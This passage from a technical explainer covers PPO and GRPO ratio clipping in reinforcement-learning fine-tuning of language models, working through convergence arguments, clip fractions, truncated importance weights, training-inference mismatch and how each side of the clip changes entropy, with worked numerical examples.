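The dual clip closes the gap. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for agents that play the video game Honor of Kings, where the training data came from many policies that could differ considerably from the current one. For negative advantages, they replaced L with

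max(L, cA), where c > 1

They set c to 3, which raises L in the example from −10 to −3. Since −3 is a constant, the token's gradient is now zero. The token keeps its full weight at ratios below 3 and contributes no gradient above 3, so the dual clip doesn't reduce the weight from 10 to 3. The token's raised probability stays where it is until other tokens or a later batch bring it down. An engineer who wants a bounded correction has to cap the weight itself, which is a different method.

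There is little evidence that the dual clip helps. Ye and colleagues trained an agent with it that won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but their ablations removed only other components. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) compared training with and without the dual clip in the same game and found it slightly better than plain PPO. The dual clip should rarely take effect when a language model is trained on fresh data, because a token's ratio can reach 3 only if its old probability was below one third.

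### What the clip does not guarantee

Because every ratio starts at 1, the clip can't limit the first update after sampling. If the learning rate is too high, that update can take a ratio from 1 to 3. The clip then stops later gradients for that token from pushing further, but it doesn't undo the damage. (The ratios can differ from 1 at the start if the training code divides by probabilities that came from other software, a case discussed below.)

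Clipping also lets ratios leave the interval, because it limits only the number that enters one term of the formula. Papers often describe it as keeping ratios inside. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), for instance, write in *Train Less, Learn More* that the clip function constrains the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Liu points out that for a single token with a positive advantage, every ratio from 1 + ε upward maximises the surrogate equally well, so once the ratio passes 1 + ε, the surrogate neither pushes it further nor pulls it back.

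A token's ratio can keep moving after clipping removes its gradient. One reason is that tokens share the model's weights, so an update meant for one token also moves others. Suppose clipping has removed the gradient of a token at a ratio of 1.25, while a similar token in another response is at 1.10. If an update raises both ratios by the same proportion and takes the second to 1.15, it takes the first to about 1.31.

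The other is momentum. The Adam optimiser moves the weights along a running average of past gradients, and at its usual setting it keeps 90% of that average at each step. If a token's gradient was steady and then drops to zero, it still contributes about 0.9 and 0.81 times as much as before to the next two updates. In a batch with four updates, a token that reaches the cap after the second update therefore moves about 1.7 steps further.

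Liu does identify one situation in which the clipped objective pulls a ratio back. Suppose the same token appears in the same context five times in a batch, three times with an advantage of 1 and twice with −1. Up to a ratio of 1.2, the three positive samples outweigh the two negative ones. Above 1.2, the positive samples have zero gradient while the negative ones still lower the ratio, so the objective is highest at exactly 1.2. In long responses, though, contexts seldom repeat after the first few tokens, so most tokens have only one sample and no others to pull the ratio back.

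The clip is not a constraint on KL divergence. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation, did limit the average KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. Schulman and colleagues plotted the first PPO update for a simulated hopping robot and found that the clipped surrogate peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02, but that figure comes from one update on one task, and the formula does not enforce it.

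Qi and colleagues explain that the clip relies on an estimate of the total variation distance between the old and new policies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens, or equivalently half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. If every token in the vocabulary had a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the distance could not exceed 0.1. But the clip checks only the one token that the old policy sampled, so the estimate is very noisy.

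They illustrate the problem with two changes in probability. The KL figures below assume that all the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

| Old and new probability | Ratio | Inside 0.8 to 1.2? | Absolute change in the token's probability | KL divergence from old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 | 0.181 |

The clip blocks any further push in the first case but allows it in the second, even though the second change has a KL divergence about 19 times as large.

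The probability ratio that is clipped is also relative to the old policy, which is replaced with every batch, rather than the reference policy. If a token's ratio reached the cap of 1.2 in every batch, its probability would rise from 0.01 to more than 0.5 in 22 batches. Limiting the total drift over a run requires a KL penalty or early stopping.

### What makes the clip act more often

The learning rate and the number of updates per batch determine how far the policy moves before the next batch. Learning rates near 0.000001 are common in language-model runs, so a single update usually changes most ratios slightly. Zheng, Liu and colleagues split each batch into four parts and made one update on each, so by the last part the policy was three updates newer than the one that generated the responses. Making several passes over each batch, as the original PPO did, lets ratios move further.

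Stale data has the same effect as extra updates. Some systems keep the hardware busy by generating responses while training continues, so the policy may be several versions ahead by the time a response reaches the optimiser.

The model's architecture can also make ratios jump. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer model of this kind, Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response. The token ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO didn't converge normally unless the training code reused the old policy's choice of experts.

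Numerical differences between the generation software and the training software matter most for low-probability tokens. If the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.0013, the ratio is 1.3 before any update. At a probability of 0.9, the same absolute difference would give a ratio of about 1.0003.

Whether this difference triggers the clip depends on the denominator of the ratio. Many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training software, which makes every ratio 1 at the start of a batch, so the mismatch doesn't trigger the clip. Qi and colleagues tested this choice on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 maths problems that the model was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. A PPO variant that used recomputed probabilities collapsed as the mismatch grew. One of their own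 methods, which had been stable, also collapsed when they switched its denominator to the recomputed probabilities.

That second run is fairly direct evidence for using the generation software's own probabilities, though it comes from one small model and a test designed to expose instability. Qi and colleagues report that skipping the recomputation also cuts training compute by about 25%.

### Measured clip fractions

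The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose gradient the clip sets to zero. Counting every ratio outside the interval would overstate it by including the two cases in which the gradient survives. Prompts on which all responses get the same reward lower the fraction, because their tokens have zero advantage and so no gradient for the clip to remove. Such prompts made up more than 35% of all prompts in runs by Zhang, Han and colleagues.

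*DCPO* (2025) explains why clip fractions tend to be low. Roughly 95% of the tokens generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a probability above 0.9 after about 60 training steps, and roughly 97% did after about 100. The ratio for these tokens can't reach an upper limit of 1.2, because a probability can't exceed 1 and 1/0.9 is about 1.11. If responses with positive advantages have the same mix of tokens, the clip can remove at most about 5% of their tokens at step 60 and 3% at step 100. The argument is weaker for negative advantages, because a token at 0.9 can still fall below 0.72, which takes its ratio past a lower limit of 0.8.

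The trend in the clip fraction during training varies with the model and the recipe. With GRPO, it rose for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and fell for those with 7 and 14 billion. With the DAPO recipe, which has a higher upper clipping limit among other changes, it rose for all four.

The clip can matter even when the clip fraction is low. In the test by Qi and colleagues, training without a clip collapsed. They then blocked only updates that would further lower the probability of a negative-advantage token after it had already dropped by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to stabilise training. A drop of at least 0.5 always means a ratio of 0.5 or less, so an ordinary clip at 0.8 would also block all of these updates if it used the same denominator.

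A high clip fraction isn't necessarily a fault either. Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which computes one ratio per response and keeps or drops the whole response. GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet improved the model more for the same amount of computation. Clip fractions are therefore comparable only between runs that define the ratio the same way.

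### Interval widths in published recipes

Schulman and colleagues got average scores of 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3 on robotics tasks where the unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39. The value of 0.2 has carried over to language models, usually with a slightly higher upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.2 below and 0.28 above as typical of DAPO, and Qi and colleagues use the same pair as their default.

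| Recipe | Ratio computed for | Room below 1 | Room above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO (2017) | Each action | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DAPO (2025) | Each token | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| GRPO baseline of Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) | Each token | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| GSPO (2025) | Each response | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| GRPO baseline of Qi and colleagues (2026) | Each token | 0.2 | 0.28 |

The higher upper limit makes a small difference to any one token. A token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before clipping sets its gradient to zero, and tokens with probabilities above 0.781 can never reach the limit.

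GSPO's limits look hundreds of times tighter because its ratio is the geometric mean of the per-token ratios in a response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, an upper limit of 1.0004 lets the probability of the whole response grow by a factor of about 1.49, and a lower limit of 0.9997 lets it shrink to about 0.74 of its old value.

An engineer who changes how the ratio is computed should therefore expect to set the clip width again. For example, *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) split an image generator's ratio for each generation step into separate ratios for parts of the image, then compared ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under the new definition. Training converged at about the same speed with all three, but the quality of the final model differed clearly. A good reward curve early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the width is right.

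## Checking whether ratio clipping moves the optimum

The ratio clip stops the updates on one batch early. With exact data, it mostly doesn't change the policy at the end of a long run, but with noisy or old data it can.

### A batch optimum held at a kink

Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the old policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the KL penalty towards that policy has β = 1. Let p be the new probability of the better response. Without clipping, the formula for the intended optimum gives p = e/(1 + e), or about 0.731.

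With ε = 0.2, the better response's term in the surrogate stops growing when its ratio reaches 1.2, which happens at p = 0.6. The other response earns 0 and contributes nothing, so the objective is

min(p, 0.6) − KL

The slope of the KL term is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.405 at p = 0.6. Just below that point the objective has slope 1 − 0.405 = 0.595. Just above it the surrogate is flat, so the KL penalty gives the objective a slope of −0.405. The batch optimum is therefore exactly 0.6, and the KL penalty makes it unique.

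The batch optimum stays at 0.6 for every positive β below 2.47, because the penalty's slope at that point, 0.405β, is less than 1. Lowering β from 1 to 0.01 therefore leaves the batch optimum at 0.6, while the intended optimum moves from 0.731 to almost 1.

The next batch starts from 0.6. The table shows how the example continues if we reset the reference policy to the latest policy before each round, or if we keep it at 0.5.

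| Round | No clip, reference reset | Clip, reference reset | Clip, reference fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.864 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.945 | 0.731 |

Clipping delays convergence here but doesn't change the limit, which depends on whether the reference is reset. With a fixed reference, the clipped run reaches the intended optimum of 0.731 in the third round and stays there. With resets, the clipped and unclipped runs both approach 1. By the fourth round the cap would be 1.2 × 0.864, which is above 1, so the clip no longer has any effect. From then on each round multiplies the odds by e in both runs, and the clipped run stays about 1.15 rounds behind.

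This result also holds for more than two responses. Every ratio starts at 1, and the clipped and unclipped surrogates are identical while the ratios stay inside the clipping interval. Suppose training has converged, so that the policy that generated a batch is also the best policy for that batch under the clipped surrogate. The clip is inactive at that policy, so the unclipped objective also has zero slope there. As a function of the probabilities, expected reward minus a KL penalty has only one peak, so the converged policy must be at that peak.

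The argument depends on exact averages and ratios that start at 1. A neural network can also converge to a poor stationary point, and clipping can affect which one it reaches by changing the path the parameters take during training.

### The clip as a hinge loss

Proofs about the whole path are harder, because the set of tokens that the clip switches off keeps changing during the updates. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, made the problem easier by rewriting the clip as a hinge loss. With s for the sign of the advantage, the clipped surrogate for one token equals

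A + ε|A| − |A| · max(0, ε − s(ρ − 1))

The first two terms don't depend on the current policy, so maximising the surrogate means minimising the last one. That term is the loss of a support vector machine, a classifier trained to put each example on the correct side of a boundary by at least a set margin. Here the sign of the advantage is the correct label, ρ − 1 is the classifier's output, ε is the margin and |A| is the weight on the example. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage has zero loss once its ratio reaches 1.2.

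They use an older result as a lemma. If a new policy never lowers the probability of an action with a positive advantage and never raises that of an action with a negative one, its expected return from every state is at least as high as the old policy's, regardless of the sizes of the advantages. An update that stops at the margin can therefore still improve the policy, provided the signs of the advantages are right.

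*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a version of PPO with clipping reaches the best possible return from every state in the limit. The proof covers a policy stored as a table, with one entry for each action in each state. It assumes exact advantages, batches in which no state appears twice, and infinitely many visits to every action in every state. The inner optimiser is entropic mirror descent, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its gradient and rescales the results to sum to 1.

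They also analysed two-layer neural network policies. The guaranteed gap to the best return shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T iterations, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. This guarantee applies to the best policy found so far, which may not be the last one. The width of the clip interval changes only the constant in front of 1/√T.

The clipping constant ε can still affect how far a run of limited length gets. In the example with resets, p rises from 0.5 to 0.864 in three rounds with ε = 0.2, but takes 28 rounds to reach that value with ε = 0.02. In both runs, p approaches 1.

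The neural variant also differs from the PPO that engineers run. The variant finds improved probabilities directly and then fits the network to them by regression, instead of following the gradient of the clipped surrogate through the network's weights. The regression uses actions drawn uniformly at random, and in a language model, drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary would almost always produce nonsense. The result makes it plausible that clipping is harmless in principle, but it doesn't cover a fine-tuning run with Adam.

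### Adding a learned critic

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu et al., 2026) studies an algorithm closer to ordinary PPO. The policy and critic learn together from the same reused batch, and the policy follows gradients of the clipped surrogate. At a kink, the code may use either slope, provided the rule for choosing between them is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the other samples.

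The analysis bounds the squared gradient of the true expected return, averaged over the run. A bound near zero means that the policy is nearly stationary, but not necessarily optimal. Clipping adds a separate term to the bound, proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)², where κ limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the current one.

A few lines of algebra give the same expression. The clip removes gradient only from tokens whose ratio ρ differs from 1 by more than ε, and for those tokens ρ is at most (1 + 1/ε)|ρ − 1|. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of |ρ − 1| is at most √(2κ). The missing gradient is therefore at most (1 + 1/ε)√(2κ) times the largest gradient a single token could contribute at a ratio of 1.

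With ε = 0.2, a KL divergence of 0.0002 limits the missing part to 12% of that maximum. At 0.02, where the surrogate peaked in Schulman and colleagues' test on a hopping robot, the limit is 120%, which gives no information. Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 at the same KL divergence makes the squared term 3.4 times as large. A narrower clip discards more of the gradient when the policy moves equally far, so it is not necessarily the more cautious setting, as Su and colleagues point out.

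The gradient shrinks to zero because κ is made to shrink as the run gets longer. If the clipping interval stays fixed, clipping then has less and less effect. This supports the view that clipping is harmless in the easy case, where each batch moves the policy very little.

Su and colleagues also make demanding assumptions. The critic must be able to represent the true values exactly, the code must not normalise advantages, and every action must keep a minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that minimum can't exceed 1/150,000, so it can't by itself limit the probability ratios to less than 150,000. One term in the bound grows with the square of the largest possible ratio. Unless a tighter limit on the ratios is available, that term alone makes the bound useless for a language model. Su and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover unrestricted neural PPO.

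Their small experiments show how the critic and the clip interact. On a task with eight steps, the clip never took effect with 16 updates per batch. With 64 updates, the part of the policy's gradient error caused by critic mistakes interacting with the clip averaged 0.0020 with a slow critic and 0.0004 with a fast one. A poor critic can give a token's advantage the wrong sign, which makes the clip limit the ratio on the wrong side.

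### An interval that leaves the target alone

The KL penalty determines how wide the clipping interval must be to leave the batch optimum unchanged. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives that width for PPO-Lite, a simplified PPO that clips the probability ratio of whole responses, uses raw rewards and resets the reference policy before each batch.

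Suppose each reward r lies between −R and R, and let η = 1/β. For a batch, each response's target probability is its old probability times exp(ηr), divided by the average of exp(ηr) under the old policy. Both exp(ηr) and its average lie between exp(−ηR) and exp(ηR), so the ratio of target to old probability lies between exp(−2ηR) and exp(2ηR). The ratio can come close to these limits. For example, if almost all responses earn −R and a very rare one earns R, the rare one's ratio is close to exp(2ηR).

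A clip with exactly these limits leaves the target as the best policy. The clipped objective takes the smaller of two terms, so it is never higher than the unclipped one, and the two objectives are equal at the target. No other policy can therefore score higher than the target under the clipped objective.

| KL coefficient β | ηR | Interval that never clips the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10R | 0.1 | 0.819 to 1.221 |
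| R | 1 | 0.135 to 7.39 |
| R/10 | 10 | 0.000000002 to 485 million |

The usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2 is guaranteed to contain the target only when β is at least about 11R. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1 or less, the target can lie far outside it. Without a KL penalty, no finite interval is wide enough. In most runs that clip at 0.2, therefore, the batch optimum stops short of the target and later batches make up the distance, as in the example above.

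The formula also links the clip range to the strength of the KL penalty, two settings that engineers often treat as substitutes. A stronger penalty keeps the target closer to the old policy, so the matching clip range is narrower. Huang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the clip complements the penalty, which defines the target and determines how hard it is to reach.

They support this with an example in which the penalty's reference matters a great deal. The base model needs six attempts or fewer, on average, to produce the best response. Policy gradient with exact gradients then steadily raises the average reward while the best response becomes exponentially rare, because other responses improve faster. A KL penalty towards the fixed base model doesn't prevent this, since it must be weak enough to permit the final improvement. According to their theory, strong penalties with frequent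 resets of the reference do prevent it.

In PPO-Lite, clipping reduces the amount of data needed. Without it, a single response with a very large ratio can dominate the estimated objective, so the batch must be large enough to average out such responses. Clipping makes the required batch size depend instead on the clipping interval, which is chosen in advance. It has no benefit in the theory for a simpler class of policies, whose ratios a strong KL penalty already limits.

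The drawback is that the objective is nonsmooth and may be harder to optimise. Huang, Jiang and colleagues don't estimate this difficulty. They assume that some procedure finds a nearly optimal policy for each batch, and count only the samples. Their theorem also requires a finite set of candidate policies that contains every round's target. Engineers usually clip the ratio for each token and take a few gradient steps, so the interval is more useful for understanding how the two settings relate than for choosing their exact values.

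### Subtracting a baseline

Without a clip, subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average surrogate by −b times the average ratio. The average ratio over responses from the old policy is always 1, so the change is constant and the best policy stays the same. With a clip, the change isn't constant, because a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the surrogate before subtraction but becomes a negative advantage afterward, and the clip limits its ratio from below.

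In the example with equal old probabilities, this made no difference because the better response reaches its upper limit just as the worse one reaches its lower limit. Now suppose the better response starts at 0.1, with rewards of 1 and 0 as before and β = 0.01. With raw rewards, the batch optimum is at 0.12, where the better response's own cap applies.

Subtracting the mean reward of 0.1 gives advantages of 0.9 and −0.1. The better response still loses its gradient when its probability reaches 0.12. The worse response's gradient continues to lower that response's probability from 0.9 until it reaches 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for the better response. Between 0.12 and 0.28, the surrogate rises with slope 0.1, while the KL penalty's slope is at most 0.013. The batch optimum is therefore 0.28.

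The probability of the better response passes 0.9 after six rounds with the baseline and after 13 without it. Both runs end in the same place, as expected from the argument about resting points. A baseline normally serves to reduce noise, but with clipping it also determines how far one batch can move the probability of a rare response.

### Noisy rewards

An imperfect verifier sometimes rewards the wrong response. If it inverts every verdict for a prompt with probability f, the average advantage shrinks from A to (1 − 2f)A. One might expect the average clipped surrogate to shrink by the same factor. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that it has an extra term:

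average surrogate = (1 − 2f) · L(ρ, A) − f · |A| · D(ρ)

Here L is the clipped surrogate and D is the distance from the ratio to the nearest end of the clipping interval, or zero inside it. Averaging the surrogate over samples can give a different result from putting the average advantage into the formula, because the clip treats positive and negative advantages differently. At a ratio of 1.5, an advantage of 1 gives a surrogate of 1.2 and an advantage of −1 gives −1.5. If a fraction f = 0.25 of the advantages are −1 and the rest are 1, the average surrogate is 0.525, but putting the average advantage of 0.5 into the formula gives 0.6.

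Beyond the clipping interval, the clean surrogate is flat, but the noisy one falls with distance from the interval, which can move the batch optimum. In the baseline example, the slope between 0.12 and 0.28 was 0.1. If a fraction f of the verdicts is inverted, the slope becomes 0.1 − 1.1f, which is negative when f exceeds about 9%.

| Setting, with the better response starting at 0.1 | Batch optimum |
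|---|---|
| No clip | Almost 1 |
| Clip, raw rewards | 0.12 |
| Clip, mean reward subtracted | 0.28 |
| The same, 10% of groups inverted | 0.12 |
| The same, using the average of the noisy advantages | 0.28 |

In this example, a 10% error rate therefore cancels the benefit of the baseline, even though it shrinks the average advantages by only a fifth. At f = 0.5, the average advantage is zero and only the extra term remains, which is one reason why rewards that carry no information can still affect training.

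These averages do not move the resting points, since D is zero at a ratio of 1. But a real optimiser follows one noisy batch at a time, which can also shift the long-run result. Suppose a response has an advantage of 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so that its average advantage is zero. If each batch holds a single sample of the response and training continues until clipping stops the update, the response's probability rises by 20% a quarter of the time and falls by 20% otherwise, an average fall of 10% per batch.

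The loss arises because the stopping point depends only on the advantage's sign. The first gradient step on a batch avoids this bias because it weights each sample by the size of its advantage. Using more samples per prompt reduces the bias, because positive and negative samples then partly offset each other within one update. A response is most at risk if it usually fails but occasionally does very well, and if training takes many steps on few samples. Removing the clip would not help, because the optimiser would then move even further in the direction of each misleading sample.

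Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of inverted verdicts by training Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. The average test score late in training was 0.890 with a clean verifier, 0.884 with verdicts inverted for 10% of groups, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. Each batch of 768 responses was used for eight updates, so ratios could leave the clipping interval. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the clip's extra term from that of the weaker signal, but together they did little harm at 10%. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of nearly three points.

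### Truncated weights and the policy they evaluate

Truncation multiplies a sample's gradient by min(ρ, c), where ρ is the same ratio and c is a cap, and treats that weight as a constant. For a token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 3, the exact weight is 3. Truncation at 1.2 reduces it to 1.2, while PPO's clip removes the gradient altogether. CISPO, a replacement for PPO's clip, uses truncated weights in the policy's loss.

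Training with truncated weights still uses every sample, but it can change the point to which learning converges. The standard example is V-trace, which Lasse Espeholt and colleagues introduced in 2018 for IMPALA, a system in which many machines generate data while another trains the model. IMPALA's critic must learn the value of a target policy π from actions chosen by an older behaviour policy μ.

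In a task with one step, the critic's prediction V stops changing when the weighted errors average to zero:

Σ μ(a) · min(c, π(a)/μ(a)) · (r(a) − V) = 0

Multiplying min(c, π(a)/μ(a)) by μ(a) gives min(cμ(a), π(a)). The solution V is therefore the average of the rewards weighted by these numbers. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the policy whose value the critic has learned.

Suppose μ gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, π gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and c = 1. The weights are min(0.9, 0.2) = 0.2 and min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.1, so the critic evaluates a policy with normalized probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. If the actions have rewards of 0 and 1, the target policy's value is 0.8, but the critic converges to 0.333, and more data does not correct the error.

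| Cap c | Policy evaluated | Value learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.333 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 8 or more | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 |

Raising the cap removes the error only once the cap reaches the largest ratio, 0.8/0.1 = 8. The error also disappears if the behaviour policy converges to the target policy, because all ratios then approach 1.

Truncation also makes the gradient depend on the baseline. If both actions earn 1 and the code subtracts no baseline, the exact policy gradient is zero. With the weights 0.2 and 0.1, the gradient on the second action's logit (its score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities) is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.14. The update makes the second action less likely, even though it is as good as the first, because the old policy rarely chose it. Subtracting a baseline of 1 makes the gradient zero again.

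### Correcting for different software

Since 2025, language-model engineers have also used truncated weights to correct the mismatch between sampling and training software. This mismatch never disappears by itself. *Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes it to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, then 0.3, gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, then 0.1, gives 0.6. The sampling and training programs add numbers in different orders, and the differences build up through the network.

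The capped weight on each token's loss is min(c, π_old/μ), where π_old and μ are the probabilities that the training and sampling software assign to the token under the old policy. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes this ratio, which measures a fault of the system, from PPO's ratio, which measures movement of the policy. Because the capped weight doesn't change as the policy trains, it adds no kink to the objective.

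Exact weights would be correct on average but too noisy. If the training software gives each token in a 1,000-token response a probability 0.5% higher than the software that generated it did, the weight for the whole response is about 147. Weighting each token separately and capping each weight at c keeps the average squared weight at or below c, so with the common cap of 2, no single token can dominate a batch.

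The formula from V-trace also gives the size of the resulting bias. Truncation drops the part of a token's training probability that exceeds c times its sampling probability. In the V-trace example with c = 1, that part was 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For a token with a sampling probability of 0.001 and a training probability of 0.003, a cap of 2 drops only 0.001. Mismatch of this kind usually shifts the target much less than training on data from a very different policy does, although many small shifts in the same direction could add up.

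A single cap also treats tokens unevenly. A token with a sampling probability above 0.5 cannot have a ratio above 2, so a cap of 2 never affects such tokens, however severe the error. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the mismatch as a shift in log-odds and found roughly the same distribution at every confidence level. The paper's method therefore truncates this shift instead of the ratio. Limiting the shift to log 2, for example, would cap the ratio at 2.00 for a token with probability 0.001, at 1.33 for one at 0.5 and at 1.05 for one at 0.9. In Killian's tests, this method put less bias on low-confidence tokens than ordinary truncation did. Raising very small weights to a minimum lowered accuracy on held-out problems, which is a reason to cap the weights only from above.

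Some systems discard responses as well. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* found that one badly mismatched token can distort an update even when the response as a whole looks normal. It also found that other responses accumulate so much mismatch over their length that the code should reject them. Rejection sets a response's weight to zero, so it removes data, as PPO's clip does, and the policy learns nothing from the kinds of response the rule tends to reject.

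An engineer can avoid the separate weight by using the sampling software's probability as the denominator of PPO's own ratio. Tests by Qi and colleagues favoured this approach. The argument about resting points then fails, because the ratios no longer start at 1. The token from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.001 in sampling and 0.0013 in training, starts at 1.3. The clip removes its gradient only when its advantage is positive, so its probability can fall even if its average advantage is zero. This one-sided push ends at a ratio of 1.2, or a probability of 0.0012, a small change that is acceptable if the run would otherwise collapse.

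None of these corrections guarantees a stable run. *Beyond Precision* found that truncating or discarding mismatched samples sometimes only delayed the collapse. It attributes the mismatch partly to the optimisation itself and proposes scheduling the learning rate as a remedy.

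## Watching entropy when ratios are clipped

The ratio clip can change how varied a policy's responses are during training, even when it does not change the final policy. PPO and GRPO train only on responses that the policy generates, so if the policy becomes nearly deterministic too early, its responses are too similar to provide much training signal.

### Why a run needs varied responses

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time. About 57% of groups contain at least one success, and almost all of those also contain a failure, so they supply a gradient. If the policy then converges on one wrong answer and its success rate drops to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success. Researchers call a rapid loss of variety in a policy's responses "entropy collapse".

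But learning itself also lowers entropy, since without a KL penalty a policy usually becomes less varied as it approaches the intended optimum. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula that Ganqu Cui and colleagues fitted to many training runs: R = −a · exp(H) + b, where a is positive. Performance R rises as entropy H falls, and reaches its limit of b − a when H is zero. According to this fit, a run with almost no entropy left can barely improve further.

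### How each side of the clip changes entropy

The lower clip, at 1 − ε_low, acts on tokens with negative advantages, and the upper clip, at 1 + ε_high, acts on tokens with positive advantages. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived how each clip affects the entropy of the next-token distribution.

Their result is easiest to read for the natural policy gradient, which here makes the same kind of update as the entropic mirror descent in the proof by Huang and colleagues. A token's surprise is −log π, and entropy H is the average surprise. Let s = −log π − H, which is positive for tokens that are more surprising than average. For a small step of size η, the change in entropy is approximately

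ηd · (E[A · s] + L − U)

L = E[max(−A, 0) · s], counting only tokens with ρ < 1 − ε_low

U = E[max(A, 0) · s], counting only tokens with ρ > 1 + ε_high

Here d is how often responses reach this position in the text, and the averages are over tokens from the current policy.

E[A · s] is the effect of the rewards without clipping. It is negative when common tokens tend to have positive advantages and rare tokens negative ones, because training then concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely.

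L is the contribution of the lower clip. Without the clip, training would keep lowering the probability of these tokens. If they are rare, the clip preserves some variety, so L is positive.

U is the term for the upper clip, which stops training from raising the probability of tokens. If those tokens are rare, raising their probability would have increased entropy, so U is positive, and subtracting it lowers entropy.

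Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The entropy is then 0.555. The common token has s = −0.45, and each rare token has s = 4.05. If a rare token has an advantage of 1 and a ratio above 1.2, U is 0.01 × 4.05, or about 0.04. If it instead has an advantage of −1 and a ratio below 0.8, L is also about 0.04.

The signs can reverse when the clip acts on the common token. Suppose that token has a negative advantage and its probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, while four other tokens have probability 0.1 each. Then H is 1.23 and the common token has s = −0.72. The lower clip stops its probability from falling further, which keeps the distribution more concentrated than it would be without the clip. L is negative here, so the lower clip reduces entropy.

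In a uniform distribution every token has s = 0, so all three terms vanish. Park and colleagues checked this with a randomly initialized Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose next-token distributions were close to uniform. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data, even with a narrow interval of 0.98 to 1.02.

The usual signs therefore depend on most of the probability being on one or a few tokens. The proof covers a single step from a single sample. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 and a small step, it requires the most likely token to have a probability of at least about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps. For Llama3-70B-Instruct, the share was between 50% and 70%, depending on the dataset.

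At a position that meets the proof's condition, the policy samples a rare token at most about 1.3% of the time, so the clip can rarely act there. Qi and colleagues found that many of the tokens the clip does remove occur where the policy is uncertain. The evidence for the usual signs at those positions comes from experiments.

### Switching each clip on and off

Park and colleagues tested the signs on checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B, using correct rewards and AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser. They made one update, copied the model and the optimiser's state, then made the next update with neither clip, one clip or both. The copies used the same data, so only the clip setting could cause a difference in entropy.

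| Clip switched on | Change in entropy, other clip off | Change in entropy, other clip on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

Together the two clips lowered entropy by 0.00094 in one update. The figures are averages over 18 comparisons, but the checkpoints came from only three training configurations of one model.

In full training runs with correct rewards, removing the upper clip led to higher entropy and removing the lower clip led to lower entropy, on both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Entropy still fell during the Qwen run without the upper clip, because the rewards themselves favoured a narrower set of answers. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't change the direction of either effect.

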